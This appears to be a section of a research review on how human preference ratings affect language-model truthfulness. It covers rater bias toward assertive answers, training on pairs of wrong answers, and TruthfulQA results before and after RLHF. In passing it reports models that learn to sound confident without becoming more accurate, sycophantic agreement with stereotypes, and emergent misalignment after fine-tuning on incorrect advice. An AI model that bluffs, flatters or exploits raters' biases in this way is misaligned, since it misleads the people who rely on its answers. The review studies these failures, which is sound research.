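Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects which errors people notice. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some answers, a hidden instruction told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". For others, it told them to sound cautious and unsure, and the rest had neither instruction. Crowdworkers then marked each answer for several kinds of error and were told to use Google or Wikipedia to check for factual ones. The researchers also checked a smaller sample themselves to estimate the true error rate.

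| Style of answer | Factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The percentages are shares of answers with at least one factual error, excluding refusals. The crowdworkers got the order backwards, finding the most errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones. The researchers found the opposite. The share of cautious answers that crowdworkers marked as wrong was more than half the researchers' share, but for assertive answers it was only about one eleventh.

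The researchers checked 300 answers across five styles (the other two varied the complexity of the language), so each rate is based on at most about 60 answers. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers and could easily be chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they admit that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Neither problem is nearly enough to explain why the crowdworkers' rate was 2.2% when the researchers' was near 25%. The cautious answers may have contained fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

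The forced format cannot explain these misses, because the crowdworkers marked each answer separately and could say that both were factually wrong. They were also allowed to check the answers, but probably lacked the time or motivation. The researchers paid £0.60 per pair and report median pay of over £13 an hour, which implies a median of less than three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error.

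Raters' general impressions of an answer also affected their judgements about its facts. As a test of attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The mismatch made the answer irrelevant but didn't make its statements any less true, yet crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers. The researchers suspect that people quickly decide an answer is bad and then expect it to contain mistakes. The same habit could lead them to accept a well-written falsehood.

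Other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. Assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, though better answers may also strike people as more assertive. In an earlier round with 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps partly because the people marking them had missed many. Raters may well see "I don't know" as a refusal to help and penalize it too.

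### Hedging and admitting ignorance

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of confident wording alone. They asked 25 people about the capitals of obscure countries and showed them only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". Participants then chose whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on confident openings almost 90% of the time and on hedged openings about 10% of the time. They relied on plain statements with no sign of confidence as often as on confident ones, so a model can gain this trust by leaving out the hedge.

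Zhou and colleagues also examined datasets of human preferences that developers use for training, and report that annotators are biased against text that expresses uncertainty. Measuring reliance alone would not reveal this bias, because someone who decides to double-check a hedged reply may still be glad of the warning.

This bias toward confident answers is partly reasonable. When the researchers gave nine chatbots multiple-choice questions, confidently worded answers were correct 53% of the time and hedged answers 32% of the time. Suppose one model gave a confident answer and another a hedged answer to the same question, and that these rates applied independently. In pairs with exactly one correct answer, the confident one would be correct about 71% of the time. The real advantage is probably smaller, since models are likely to hedge on harder questions, but a rater who cannot check the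 answers still does better by choosing the confident one than by ignoring tone. Training on these choices is a problem, however, because a model can learn to sound certain without becoming more accurate.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models used for PPO tend to give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, regardless of the answers' quality. One remedy it proposes is to include explicit confidence scores in the reward model's training, so that the reward model learns to connect confidence with quality. This reduced calibration error in the trained language models, with performance comparable to that of ordinary PPO. Developers can therefore correct this bias toward confidence, at least when models state their confidence explicitly.

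In all these experiments, people might have chosen confident falsehoods because they believed them. Bar-Or Nirman, Weizman and Azaria (2024) removed that explanation in *Fool Me, Fool Me*. They showed 71 US crowdworkers pairs of ChatGPT answers about recent events unknown to the model. In one answer ChatGPT admitted that it might not know, and in the other it gave false information. The instructions described the pairs this way, so participants could tell which answer was false. They still preferred the false answer in 69.6% of their 355 choices.

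The researchers then gave a new group of 80 people the same kind of choice, but with some responsibility. After choosing, they had to judge whether a sentence from the ChatGPT response was true or false, and wait 30 seconds if they got it wrong. They picked the false answer 68.25% of the time, almost as often as the first group. In 85% of these cases they then judged the sentence correctly, so most of them seem to have understood what they had chosen.

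Having to judge statements did affect a different choice, between two versions of an answer with the same text. One version marked which statements were true and which were false. Participants who only had to choose picked the unmarked version about 60% of the time, compared with 51% for those who had to judge a sentence afterwards. Participants commented that the markings helped with fact-checking but that the plain version looked neater. The size of the shift is uncertain because the researchers compared each group with an even split rather than with the other group, and each person made five choices. The result is also weak evidence about truthfulness, since both versions contained the same falsehoods.

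Better fact-checking would not have changed the choice between a falsehood and an admission of ignorance, because the participants already had the facts. The forced format may have contributed to the choice, since neither answer told the user what happened and participants could not reject both. The wording of the task, which asked which response people preferred, probably mattered too. When the researchers asked about values directly, the same participants rated accuracy as more important than confidence. Some commented that an admission of ignorance increased their trust in ChatGPT.

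### Clinicians, and raters who can check

Frick and colleagues assume that experts would always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing this with data from an evaluation platform for medical AI, where more than 700 clinicians compared answers to clinical questions without knowing which models had written them. They also rated each answer on several criteria from −2 to +2, with negative scores for misleading or unsafe content. About 5,160 comparisons had ratings for both answers.

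Clinicians chose the answer they had rated more accurate in 61.0% of these comparisons and the one they had rated less accurate in only 2.1%. They had rated the two answers equally accurate in the other 36.9%. When a clinician's accuracy ratings differed, she picked the more accurate answer about 97% of the time. The same calculation for harmlessness gives 93%. Both rates are far higher than the 70% in the two-feature example.

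Elhassan and colleagues draw a gloomier conclusion. They count ties along with contradictions and point out that in 39.0% of votes the chosen answer was no more accurate than the other. A tie is hardly a failure of judgement, since a clinician choosing between two equally accurate answers has to use some other criterion. But training on that vote would reward whatever criterion the clinician used, which may have been length, since the winning answers were systematically longer.

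To compare the influence of safety and presentation, the researchers predicted the clinicians' choices from different sets of ratings. They measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 when the features do not improve the prediction. Accuracy and harmlessness together scored 0.551. Length, clarity and completeness scored slightly higher, at 0.588, and Elhassan and colleagues conclude that surface features outweigh safety. But all the features together reached only 0.731, so the two sets must overlap a great deal, with clinicians mostly finding the same answers clear, complete and accurate. Calling completeness a surface feature is also questionable in medicine, where leaving out a warning sign can harm a patient.

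The 97% figure also has a weakness, because the same clinician supplied both the choice and the ratings. It shows that clinicians rarely choose against their own view of the facts, which may be wrong. A clinician misled by a fluent answer could prefer it and rate it accurate, as Hosking's crowdworkers seem to have done with assertive answers. Different clinicians also agreed less about accuracy than about broader qualities such as fairness, which suggests that the facts are not always clear to experts.

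Elhassan and colleagues also claim that expertise does not protect raters from being swayed by fluent writing, but their data cannot show whether this is true because they had no lay raters to compare with the clinicians. None of these experiments had people with and without expertise, extra time or reference material judge the same answers, so the effect of each can only be estimated by comparing quite different tasks.

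Sharma's crowdworkers mostly chose the truth, even though they were not allowed to look anything up. Hosking's crowdworkers missed most of the factual errors despite instructions to use Google or Wikipedia. A likely reason is that the correct answer in Sharma's study explained what was wrong with the other one, whereas Hosking's workers had to suspect an error before they would search for it. Raters who compare two false answers are in a similar position to Hosking's workers, because the answers may contradict each other but neither contains the truth that would show what is wrong with the other.

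## An experiment that trained on wrong answers only

People who compare two false answers often cannot tell what is wrong with either. In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao and colleagues instead asked language models which of two wrong answers was closer to the truth, then trained a model only on those pairs. The trained model became slightly more accurate, which suggests that labels on false answers can teach more than style, though the experiment leaves some doubt about whether the labels caused the improvement.

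### How the researchers made the pairs

Yao and colleagues began with questions whose answers they knew. Three models (Meta's Llama-3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o) answered each question ten times. The researchers threw out every correct answer and paired up the wrong ones. For each of the four tasks, they chose a score from 0 to 1 to measure how wrong each answer was.

| Task | What the model had to do | How close a wrong answer came to the truth |
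|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | Choose the option that fills three blanks correctly | Share of the blanks filled correctly |
| NLGraph | Find the shortest path through a network | How near the path's length was to the shortest |
| Biographies | Write about a named person | Share of statements that Wikipedia passages support |
| COM² | Answer a multiple-choice question about common sense | Plausibility, according to a model called Vera |

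For the path task, the score was

closeness = 1 − |length given − shortest length| / (longest length − shortest length)

If the shortest path has length 5 and the longest has length 17, an answer of 8 scores 0.75 and an answer of 11 scores 0.5.

"Wrong" meant something different in each task. A crossword option with two of three blanks right is mostly true. A biography counted as wrong unless more than 90% of its statements had support, and in the wrong biographies that Llama wrote before training, an average of 53% did. A label that favors the better of two such biographies rewards true statements, which a label on the two answers about television cannot do. On COM², a false answer counted as less wrong if Vera scored it as more plausible, and a plausible falsehood can mislead people more than an absurd one.

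### Judging which answer is less wrong

GPT-4o supplied the training labels in two ways. In one, pairwise judging, it had to pick the better of two answers "based on their correctness" and finish by naming output 1 or 2, with no option for a tie. Language models often favor an answer because of its position, so the researchers asked again with the order swapped and dropped the pair if the verdicts conflicted. GPT-4o gave the same verdict both times for only 59.8% of pairs.

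In the other method, GPT-4o scored five answers to a question together, giving each a whole number from 0 to 5 for correctness. The researchers then kept only the pairs with the largest score gaps, either the top half or the top tenth. The table shows how often each method preferred the answer closer to the truth, which guessing would do half the time.

| Method | Label accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prefer the longer answer | 48.9% |
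| GPT-4o, forced choice on every pair | 56.2% |
| GPT-4o, choices that survived the swap | 62.4% |
| GPT-4o scores, top half of gaps | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o scores, top tenth of gaps | 70.9% |

Choosing the longer answer was slightly less accurate than guessing, and its accuracy fell to 47.4% on the tenth of pairs that differed most in length. A rater who preferred long answers would therefore produce labels with almost no information about truth on these tasks.

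The 70.9% figure depends on discarding nine pairs in ten. When GPT-4o had to choose on every pair, as a human rater does under a forced format, it was right only 56.2% of the time. The training labels were therefore binary but not strictly forced, since GPT-4o could in effect skip a pair by contradicting itself or giving similar scores.

Judging was hardest when both answers were almost entirely false. On the crosswords, even among the tenth of pairs with the largest score gaps, GPT-4o preferred an answer with one correct blank to an answer with none only 52.9% of the time, compared with 86.7% for two correct blanks over one.

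### What training changed

Yao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs per run. The wrong answers came either from Llama alone or from all three models. The labels came from one of three GPT-4o methods (swapped pairs, top half or top tenth) or from the closeness scores, which the researchers called an oracle. The table gives the average of these eight combinations for each task.

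| Task | Closeness of wrong answers | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Crosswords | 0.466 → 0.523 | 55.5% → 58.7% | 0.235 → 0.222 |
| NLGraph | 0.750 → 0.829 | 14.2% → 22.5% | 0.649 → 0.542 |
| Biographies | 0.532 → 0.667 | 2.7% → 8.0% | 0.576 → 0.521 |
| COM² | 0.312 → 0.337 | 66.9% → 68.3% | 0.053 → 0.052 |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and how often it was right. Confidence was taken from the probabilities the model gave its own words. Averaged across the four tasks, closeness rose by 0.074, accuracy rose by 0.045, and calibration error fell by 0.044.

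These gains are less certain than their consistency suggests. The tests used about 62 questions per task, except for the paths task, which used about 38. All the runs used one random seed, and the researchers warn that results were sensitive to the training settings. Accuracy on the crosswords rose in all eight combinations, but each was compared with the same measurement of the untrained model. If that measurement was low by chance, all eight could look like improvements. The gains on paths and biographies are larger and harder to explain this way.

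Calibration error fell with both kinds of labels, but the model's confidence appears to have risen with one and fallen with the other. On the path task, the model was right 14.2% of the time before training, with a calibration error of 0.649. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 79%. After training on its own answers with top-tenth labels, its accuracy was 29.2% and its calibration error 0.578, which implies a confidence of about 87%. The error fell because accuracy rose more than confidence. With swapped pairwise labels, implied confidence fell to about 67%, while accuracy rose only to 17.9%. Training on false pairs therefore does not always raise confidence, and the effect seems to depend on how the judge chose the pairs.

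### The biographies in detail

Before training, 2.7% of Llama's biographies passed the 90% threshold. The best training run, which used answers from all three models and top-tenth labels, raised this to 12.9%. All the published rates for this task match whole numbers out of 186, which suggests that the test used three biographies for each of 62 people. If so, 5 biographies passed before training and 24 in the best run.

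When the pairs came only from Llama's own wrong biographies, better labels went with larger gains:

| Labels | Label accuracy | Biographies that passed | Closeness of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 2.7% | 0.532 |
| Scores, top half | 67.7% | 4.3% | 0.661 |
| Swapped pairs | 68.9% | 5.9% | 0.670 |
| Scores, top tenth | 79.5% | 7.5% | 0.682 |
| Oracle | 100% | 10.8% | 0.695 |

This is the clearest sign in the experiment that the model learned from the content of the labels. Pass rates differ only slightly, by three to six biographies between neighboring rows if the total was 186. The closeness scores, which use all the biographies that failed, follow the same order.

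A biography could score well and still badly mislead its reader. Yao and colleagues present one of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva as a success because the share of supported statements rose from 83.6% to 92.5%. The earlier version correctly reported that Lula had returned to the presidency of Brazil in January 2023. The higher-scoring version left this out and said that he was in prison. Every statement has equal weight in the score and omissions do not lower it, so a model could also raise its score by sticking to safer claims. Another biography of Lula, presented as a failure with a score of 77.0%, said that he won the 2018 election and lost office in 2016.

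### Adding correct answers

For three of the tasks, Yao and colleagues also trained on pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, and on an equal mix of these pairs and wrong-only pairs. They left out the biography task because it has no clearly defined correct answer. The table compares runs that used answers from all three models, with top-tenth labels for the wrong-only pairs.

| Training pairs | Knowledge Crosswords | COM² | NLGraph |
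|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5% | 66.9% | 14.2% |
| Wrong only | 56.5% | 67.7% | 30.3% |
| Right over wrong | 78.7% | 71.1% | 26.8% |
| Half of each | 71.1% | 65.5% | 30.8% |

Right-over-wrong pairs raised accuracy by 0.134 on average, more than twice as much as the wrong-only pairs in the table. Most of the advantage came from the crosswords. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gives a reason to expect some advantage, because it found that the quality of the preferred answers affects DPO's results much more than the quality of the rejected ones.

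On the path task, by contrast, wrong-only training did better than right-over-wrong training when the answers came only from Llama, reaching 29.2% compared with 15.3%. A likely reason is that Llama solved few of these problems, so it could supply correct answers only for the easier ones, while wrong-only pairs were available for the hard ones too.

The best mixture improved calibration the most, lowering the error by 0.107 on average. Yao and colleagues suggest that preference training usually harms calibration because it lacks comparisons between wrong answers. Their evidence for this is weak, because the best wrong-only method lowered the error by almost as much, 0.100, on the same three tasks. The best mixture's results on the path task also match those of a wrong-only run on all three measures, which may be a copying error. If that mixture is excluded, the next-best one still does slightly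 better than the best wrong-only method, lowering the error by 0.103.

Right-over-wrong training can worsen calibration. With answers from all three models, it raised the calibration error on COM² from 0.053 to 0.183. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) also reports that DPO worsened the calibration of a 4-billion-parameter model, whereas supervised fine-tuning on the same data left it well calibrated. In that study, the preferred answers were the correct training labels. The rejected answers were random wrong labels on some tasks and empty text on others, so the model had little chance to learn finer distinctions between errors.

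### Whether the labels caused the gains

Across all four tasks, the accuracy of the labels was almost unrelated to how much the model's accuracy improved (correlation 0.002) and only weakly related to how much its closeness improved (0.260). Averaged over the tasks, the oracle labels and GPT-4o's labels each raised accuracy by 0.045.

The problem is clearest in COM². GPT-4o's swapped judgements of Llama's answers were right only 53.3% of the time, barely better than chance, yet training on them raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. Training on the oracle labels raised it by 2.0 points. Either training improved the model regardless of the labels, or both gains are noise.

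Yao and colleagues did not report a run with random labels, which could have separated these explanations. Such a run would use the same questions, pairs and training settings, but the preferred answer in each pair would be chosen at random. If the model improved just as much, the gain could not have come from choosing the less wrong answer. It might have come from practice with the format of the tasks, or from lowering the probability of many wrong answers at once. These possibilities are realistic because, in the mathematics experiment by Lee and colleagues, a model improved even when it was trained to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones.

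A random control can reveal such effects even when the real labels also matter. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) trained models on human-written responses weighted by people's preferences, and also with those weights reshuffled among the responses to each prompt. The real weights improved the models' ability to tell preferred responses from others more than any of the forty reshuffles did. But every reshuffle made the models worse at predicting human text, by at least as much as the real weights did, so that harm did not depend on what people had preferred. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) describes a similar control as matching the pressure of training while removing most of the information.

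The weak link with label accuracy may have a more favorable explanation. If a judge's mistakes are scattered, they partly cancel out over 4,000 pairs, and labels that are right 62% of the time push the model in much the same direction as perfect ones. The top-tenth labels also came from pairs with large score gaps, while the oracle runs did not filter pairs this way, so clearer pairs could have made up for some wrong labels.

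Mistakes that follow a pattern are more damaging than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reversed some labels in Anthropic's comparison data before training a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO. With no reversals, the model ranked 63.3% of test pairs correctly. Reversing 40% of labels at random reduced this to 57.0%, but reversing only 10% according to the answers' length reduced it to 51.7%. Human raters who consistently favor confident or long answers also make mistakes that follow a pattern. Yao and colleagues measured how badly the length rule did as a judge, but they did not train a model on its labels, so their results do not show what happens when raters choose between falsehoods by style.

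### Later tests of the idea

In the main follow-up, Geng and colleagues treat the wrong-only experiment as preliminary evidence for their own theory and add a control it lacked. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter version, using 50,000 prompts. Its average score on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, the average fell to 63.2. The direction of the preference therefore mattered, though the differences were small and many of the answers were presumably correct.

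Training on pairs with a real difference in quality did not always improve the model. Geng and colleagues also trained a model on answers from a 72-billion-parameter model paired with answers from 32- or 14-billion-parameter models in the same family. Preferring the largest model's answers made the trained model worse overall, and the probability of both answers in a pair fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that this fall is especially harmful when both answers are much better than what the model would have written, because training then suppresses good behaviour. If both answers are very bad, the model might instead improve because it becomes less likely to give either. This would be another way for training on wrong answers only to raise accuracy without good labels.

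The choice of algorithm also matters. Yao and colleagues tried four alternatives to DPO on the path task without tuning them. SimPO collapsed in all six setups, another method collapsed in four, and the other two made the model worse than before training. Geng and colleagues later got good results with SimPO, so the failures may reflect poor settings more than a limit of training on wrong answers only.

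### When less wrong points toward right

The path task shows why comparing two wrong answers can be useful. If the correct answer is 5 and the model is taught that 8 is better than 11, a model that learns to look for shorter paths gets closer to the correct answer. It can improve on both answers without ever seeing a correct one. Similarly, learning to make better-supported statements in biographies helps a model write about people who were not in the training data.

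Many factual questions have no such direction. Learning that "can damage your eyes" is better than "very dangerous" would not teach a model that sitting close to the television is harmless. At most, the model might learn to make weaker claims. Yao and colleagues tested two sets of questions for which they had no measure of how wrong an answer was. On medical multiple-choice questions, accuracy started at 56.6% and ended between 54.8% and 56.5% in four runs. On university science problems, it started at 10.5% and ended between 6.8% and 10.8%. The changes are small, but they show no sign that training on wrong answers helped.

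Training on wrong answers can also bring a model's wrong answers closer to correct without making many more of its answers correct. After training models on shortest-path problems, Yao and colleagues tested them on a related problem, finding the maximum flow through a network. With GPT-4o's labels, the closeness of wrong answers rose from 0.112 to at least 0.326, while accuracy went from 6.9% to between 6.6% and 10.9%. On a second test of common sense, training on COM² lowered accuracy in six of eight runs. A closer answer is an improvement for someone who needs a rough estimate, but it may be worth nothing to someone asking a yes-or-no question.

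Imitating wrong answers may also make a model misbehave in ways these accuracy tests would not detect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on incorrect advice made models behave badly on a broad set of other questions, and that subtle errors had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) had models rewrite solutions to make them progressively more wrong, and found that misalignment increased with how wrong the fine-tuning answers were. These results are consistent only if a subtle error can be as wrong as an obvious one, which is plausible for advice.

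Both studies trained models to imitate deliberately wrong answers, while Yao and colleagues trained them on comparisons between mistakes that models had made while trying to answer correctly. A model trained on its own mistakes may not have to say anything it treats as false. The risk could be greater when developers add an SFT term to DPO, because SFT trains the model to imitate answers.

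## TruthfulQA scores before and after preference training

Ordinary preference data contain pairs of every kind, and researchers usually judge their effect by testing a model before and after the whole training process. Results on TruthfulQA have been mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2022 that RLHF raised their models' scores, at least for the larger ones. Li and colleagues later trained four smaller models on Anthropic's preference comparisons, and all four scored lower afterward.

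### InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues had people judge InstructGPT's free-form answers to the TruthfulQA questions. They claim in the introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the results section they call the improvement "small but significant". They mention in the acknowledgements that automatic scoring had overstated the gains of the PPO models, which may explain the mismatch. The more modest description is safer because human judgements are a better guide than the automatic scores.

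GPT-3 was also at a disadvantage because the test's creators had picked many of the questions because it got them wrong. On the remaining questions, InstructGPT's lead shrank by a couple of percentage points but was still significant. Only the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, did worse than a GPT-3 of the same size, and the difference was slight. A version of that model trained without the extra pretraining text did not have this problem.

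The researchers also tried a prompt that told the models to reply "I have no comment" when they were unsure. With this prompt, the PPO models tended to give truthful but uninformative answers rather than confident falsehoods, and GPT-3 was worse at this. Preference training seems to have had the opposite effect here from the two-feature example, where it taught a model to bluff.

The likely reason is that OpenAI's instructions asked raters to reward "epistemic humility", even though the raters put helpfulness above truthfulness during training. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the raters came to favor hedged answers and that the reward model learned this from them. InstructGPT could hedge too much as a result. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, GPT-3 answered that pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT answered that the outcome could not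 be predicted accurately, and listed the destruction of the pumpkin as one of several possibilities. So pairwise comparison does not inherently favor confident answers, and instructions can apparently lead raters to prefer hedged ones.

InstructGPT did less well on questions that assume something false. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories and attributed one to "some experts". Ouyang and colleagues blame a shortage of such questions in the training data. The comparison format may add to the problem, because if every answer a rater sees accepts the false premise, ranking them can't teach the model to reject it.

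These results don't isolate the effect of the comparisons, because InstructGPT also had supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and GPT-3 did not. The same problem affects another well-known result from the paper, that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41% of the time on tasks such as summarization, where an answer should contain only information from the supplied text. The paper's main text shows the SFT model's rate only as a bar in a chart that pools all model sizes (an appendix covers the sizes separately). Anyone using that chart therefore has to judge the bar's height to check the common claim that the SFT model made things up less often than either InstructGPT or GPT-3, which would mean that the comparisons undid part of the gain.

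Even a clearly lower rate of invented content for the SFT model would be hard to interpret, because its summaries may have been short, leaving fewer chances to include something invented. In a separate test of toxic language, its answers were the least toxic but raters liked them least, and Ouyang and colleagues thought they might be very short or degenerate.

### Anthropic's assistant

Anthropic's result is more direct evidence about the effect of comparisons because Bai and colleagues skipped SFT. Before reinforcement learning, they used only context distillation, a light form of training they liken to giving the model a prompt. RLHF then improved large models' accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, and the improvement grew with model size. The researchers had not focused on honesty and had expected methods other than human feedback to be better at producing it.

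The models do not seem to have learned new facts. RLHF improved the larger models, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, on all of the general language tests that Bai and colleagues used except TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of trivia. A model can do better on TruthfulQA without knowing more if it becomes less likely to repeat popular misconceptions that it could already have recognised as false. The models could plausibly have learned this from raters who were asked to choose the more helpful and honest reply.

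Unlike large models, small models performed worse on a wide range of tests after RLHF. Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

### Better answers, worse calibration

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, also did better on TruthfulQA after RLHF, but its confidence on multiple-choice exam questions became less well calibrated. These two changes are compatible. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer one point higher than the alternative and β = 0.5, the formula for the optimal solution multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4. The model's confidence rises to about 95%, but its top answer stays the same, so it is still right 70% of the time.

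This is only one way calibration could suffer, and it may not be what happened to GPT-4, but there is some evidence of the same narrowing in smaller models. Li and colleagues measured the perplexity of text that their models wrote, which is lower when a model is more certain of each next word. Perplexity fell in all four models. In Meta's Llama-7B, it fell from 6.38 before training to 5.72 after PPO and 5.94 after DPO. Some of the drop came from SFT in every case. The prompts were chosen to elicit toxic language rather than facts, so the measurements show that the models became more certain in general, but not that they became overconfident about facts.

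### Four smaller models

Li and colleagues trained Llama-7B and three openly available Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, on about 100,000 of Anthropic's comparisons. After SFT on the preferred replies, they trained each model separately with PPO and DPO. The reward model for PPO predicted 69% of the raters' choices on new pairs, close to the 72% that OpenAI's reward model achieved with OpenAI's raters.

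Each TruthfulQA prompt contained a question with four or five possible answers and an instruction to repeat the correct one. After training, accuracy was 25% lower on average across the four models and two algorithms, and SFT accounted for most of the drop.

That 25% is almost certainly a relative change, such as a drop from 40% to 30%. The paper seems to calculate the 31% improvement on an ethics test, reported just before it, in the same way. On that test, the share of wrongful actions that the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and to 40.3% with DPO. These are relative reductions of 33% and 29%, which average 31%.

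The final paper shows TruthfulQA accuracy for each model only in a chart. In the first version, from April 2024, Li and colleagues gave exact figures for a somewhat different experiment, which used only Pythia models and included three very small ones:

| Parameters | Before training | SFT | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% |
| 160 million | 5.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.8% |
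| 410 million | 8.5% | 2.6% | 3.4% | 6.6% |
| 2.8 billion | 36.8% | 13.8% | 10.2% | 34.1% |
| 6.9 billion | 37.9% | 25.6% | 24.2% | 30.5% |

Random guessing would score between 20% and 25%. The two largest models began well above that level. After SFT and PPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter model was close to it and the 2.8-billion-parameter model was far below it.

### Why a model can score below chance

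A model that guesses among the options on all 817 questions should get at least 160 right. The smallest model got only about 36 right before training and none after SFT, so it must mostly have been writing something other than one of the options, which counted as wrong regardless of content.

Li and colleagues recognised this problem and dropped the three smallest models from the final version, because models needed at least 1.4 billion parameters to follow the answer formats consistently. They also found that, before any training, the remaining models repeated one of the options as instructed at rates from 91.8% for the smallest Pythia model to 100% for Llama-7B. These rates don't show whether the models still followed the instruction after training, which matters for interpreting the 25% fall.

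SFT may have made the models worse at multiple-choice questions because it taught them to imitate chat replies, which seldom repeat one option from a list. In one training example that Li and colleagues identified as probably bad for truthfulness, a user asks for the best-selling candy in the United States. In the preferred reply, the assistant asks whether the user might be more interested in a type of candy and says that there is a lot of candy. A model that learned to answer this way would lose points on a multiple-choice test even if it had learned no new facts or falsehoods.

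A model could score below chance because it failed to follow the answer format or because it strongly tended to choose misconceptions, since TruthfulQA's wrong options are meant to be tempting. Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these explanations, and reading the answers may not always do so either. In one example in the paper, which asks whether more people are alive today or have died in the past, the model gives the number of the correct option followed by the text of a wrong one.

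Two of the paper's other tests suggest that training changed how the models responded to questions in general. One test asked whether they agreed with stereotypes about groups of people, and "no" was always the right answer. Agreement rose from less than 40% to more than 80%. In the first version of the experiment, the two largest models agreed with every stereotype after PPO. The ethics test asked whether actions were wrong, and "yes" was always the right answer because Li and colleagues used only wrongful actions. Performance improved on that test. A model that became more inclined to say "yes" would produce both results.

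Li and colleagues attribute the increased agreement to sycophancy, and they may well be right. A habit of saying "yes" would make a model less truthful in conversation, since users often ask chatbots to confirm something false. But this would be a different problem from the loss of factual accuracy that the TruthfulQA result appears to show.

### The part played by comparisons

In the first version of the experiment, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had lost 26.6 percentage points by the end of PPO, 23.0 of them during SFT. The 6.9-billion-parameter model had lost 13.7 points, 12.3 of them during SFT. The further loss during PPO was therefore 3.6 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger. The 1.4-point loss is about 11 questions, which could easily be chance.

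The DPO results are harder to interpret because it is unclear which model DPO started from. If it started from the SFT model, as in the final version, then training on comparisons recovered most of the accuracy that the 2.8-billion-parameter model had lost in SFT and about two-fifths of the larger model's loss. But the first version presents SFT, PPO and DPO as three separate methods, so its DPO models may have started from the original ones. In that case, DPO on its own lowered accuracy by 2.7 and 7.4 points. The larger loss, about 60 questions, would be real evidence that comparisons did some harm.

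The comparisons may be partly responsible for SFT's effects, because Li and colleagues trained the models to imitate the replies that raters preferred. Even when both replies were bad, SFT trained the model to write the preferred one. When both replies are false, this is arguably worse than DPO, which at least compares the preferred reply with the rejected one. Training another model to imitate the rejected replies would help to show whether the raters' choices mattered. If its accuracy fell just as far, the cause would be imitation of chat replies in general.

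The researchers also estimated how much each training example contributed to the changes they saw. A few examples seem to account for most of SFT's effect on the truthfulness of the largest Pythia model. If so, removing a small number of bad replies might prevent much of the damage. But such estimates are approximate, and these examples could equally be the replies that most disrupted the answer format.

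### Why the results point in opposite directions

The three experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues | Li and colleagues, final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 175 billion parameters | 52 billion | 7 billion |
| Answers imitated in SFT | Written by contractors | No SFT | Preferred replies from comparisons |
| TruthfulQA format | Free-form answers, judged by people | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, model repeats an option |
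| Change in score | Small rise, except in one 1.3-billion model | Rise in large models | Fall in all four models |

Instructions to raters cannot explain why Anthropic's models improved while Li's models got worse, because both were trained with comparisons from the same crowdworkers. The instructions may help explain InstructGPT's result, since its contractors were told to reward humility.

Model size fits the pattern better. Bai and colleagues found that the benefit of RLHF grew with size, the only InstructGPT model that got worse was one of the smallest, and Li and colleagues' models were all small. Li and colleagues still expect larger models to behave like theirs, because earlier research had not found larger models to be inherently more trustworthy. That is a weak argument for TruthfulQA, where Anthropic had already found the opposite with much the same data. However, Li and colleagues'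 own experiment provides little evidence about size. They trained the 1.4-billion-parameter model with an SFT learning rate fifty times that of the two largest models, so the smaller models could have changed more simply because each training step was larger.

The answer format probably explains much of the difference. The original multiple-choice scoring only compares the probabilities a model gives the options, so a model cannot lose points for chatting or for mixing up the numbers. In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for the tests of stereotypes and ethics, because some of their models were small, but they did not compare probabilities for TruthfulQA. If they had, and accuracy had still fallen, they would have a much stronger case that training made the models less truthful.

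SFT is the other strong candidate explanation, because Anthropic left it out and Li and colleagues traced most of the decline in their models' scores to it. OpenAI did use SFT, but on answers its contractors wrote for the purpose. The three experiments therefore give little reason to think that training against a reward model lowers TruthfulQA scores, and somewhat more reason to worry about training a small model to imitate the answers that won comparisons.

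### Weaknesses of the test, and its successors

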